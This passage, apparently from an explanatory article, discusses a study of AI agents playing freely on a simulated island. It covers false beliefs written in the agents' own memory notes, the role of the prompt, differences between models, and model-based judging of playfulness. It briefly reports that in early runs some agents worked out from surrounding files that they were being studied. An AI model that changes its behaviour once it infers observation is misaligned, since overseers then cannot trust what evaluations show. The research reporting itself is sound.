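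Some of the notes were harmful. One agent had written that blocks placed by hand do not stack reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this false belief, the agent built taller towers. Two experienced agents never built a tower of more than four blocks, though every newcomer did. Another agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time trying. It never got onto a platform in its 30 hours or in the tests. An animal that practises a movement badly may also form a bad habit, but a written rule can stop an agent from ever collecting the evidence that would correct the rule.

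Even a true note can hinder an agent. After the agent lost its jumping throw, it put more objects on the Spire, perhaps because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

These tests show that experience on the island helped, but not that play helped more than another use of the time would have. To test that, the researchers would need a third group that spent 30 hours on assigned tasks or on a systematic survey of the island. One newcomer discovered the rock's effect within its single hour of testing, after it had built two towers, decided that two was the maximum, and gone off to explore.

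### Where the activity came from

Cloos and colleagues gave the agents no task, but a file told each agent that it was "naturally curious", got bored easily, and loved exploring and learning new things. The researchers therefore ran five more copies of Opus 4.7 without this file and with much shorter instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

With only five runs, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference, and the agents still received other encouragement. The memory files still contained instructions to record techniques and hypotheses, and to note what would confirm or refute them. Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The researchers introduced the hourly resets because, after a few hours without one, agents became less active and often fell into idle loops. The agents may need less encouragement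 to stay active than the original prompt gave, but they did not stay active for 30 hours unaided.

The choice of model mattered more than the character. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the same description but did far fewer kinds of things than the Opus 4.7 agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. Each model ran in its own company's coding software, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the Opus 4.7 agents' activities were varied even without the description, and the other agents' activities were not very varied with it, so most of the disposition probably comes from how each company trained its model.

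Models also did much of the judging. Opus 4.7 sorted the agents' activities into categories, and Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, rated how playful they were. Opus 5 gave Opus 4.7 a total playfulness score about five times that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. The researchers hid the models' names from the judge, but a judge from the same family may still favour a familiar way of writing. It may also mistake a vivid description for a playful act, although it was told to score only actions in the world. The tower counts and throwing times avoid these problems because they don't depend on anyone's idea of play.

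Cloos and colleagues say they do not explain how the behaviour arose. They argue that memorised examples can't fully account for it, because the agents learned facts about an island that did not exist during their training. This argument is convincing about what the agents learned, but much less so about why they set out to learn it. An agent that builds a sundial, plays basketball or lays out Orion in cubes is drawing on things people have written about. Human text has many curious characters who explore islands, and a model that predicts text well can continue such a story. The agents may also have inferred that someone was watching. In early runs with weaker isolation, some worked out from the surrounding files that they were in an experiment.

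The model's exploring could also come from earlier training by reward. After a model has learned to predict text, companies normally train it further on tasks such as programming, where looking around and testing ideas often lead to success. A habit of exploring could carry over from those tasks to an island where nothing earns a reward. Delayed reward would then have helped teach the habit, much as meta-training taught agents to pull an informative lever. But the island study can't separate this effect from the influence of human text, or of training meant to give the model a curious personality. A better test would compare copies of one model saved before and after each stage of its training.

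None of these agents was learning from scratch. The boxes agent had to find out by trial that a closed box opens, but an Opus 4.7 agent could already plan, write programs and design an experiment, and it knew what a tower was. Unlike an infant taking her first steps, it also left notes, which show that it expected to use what it learned even though it did not know about the four tests.
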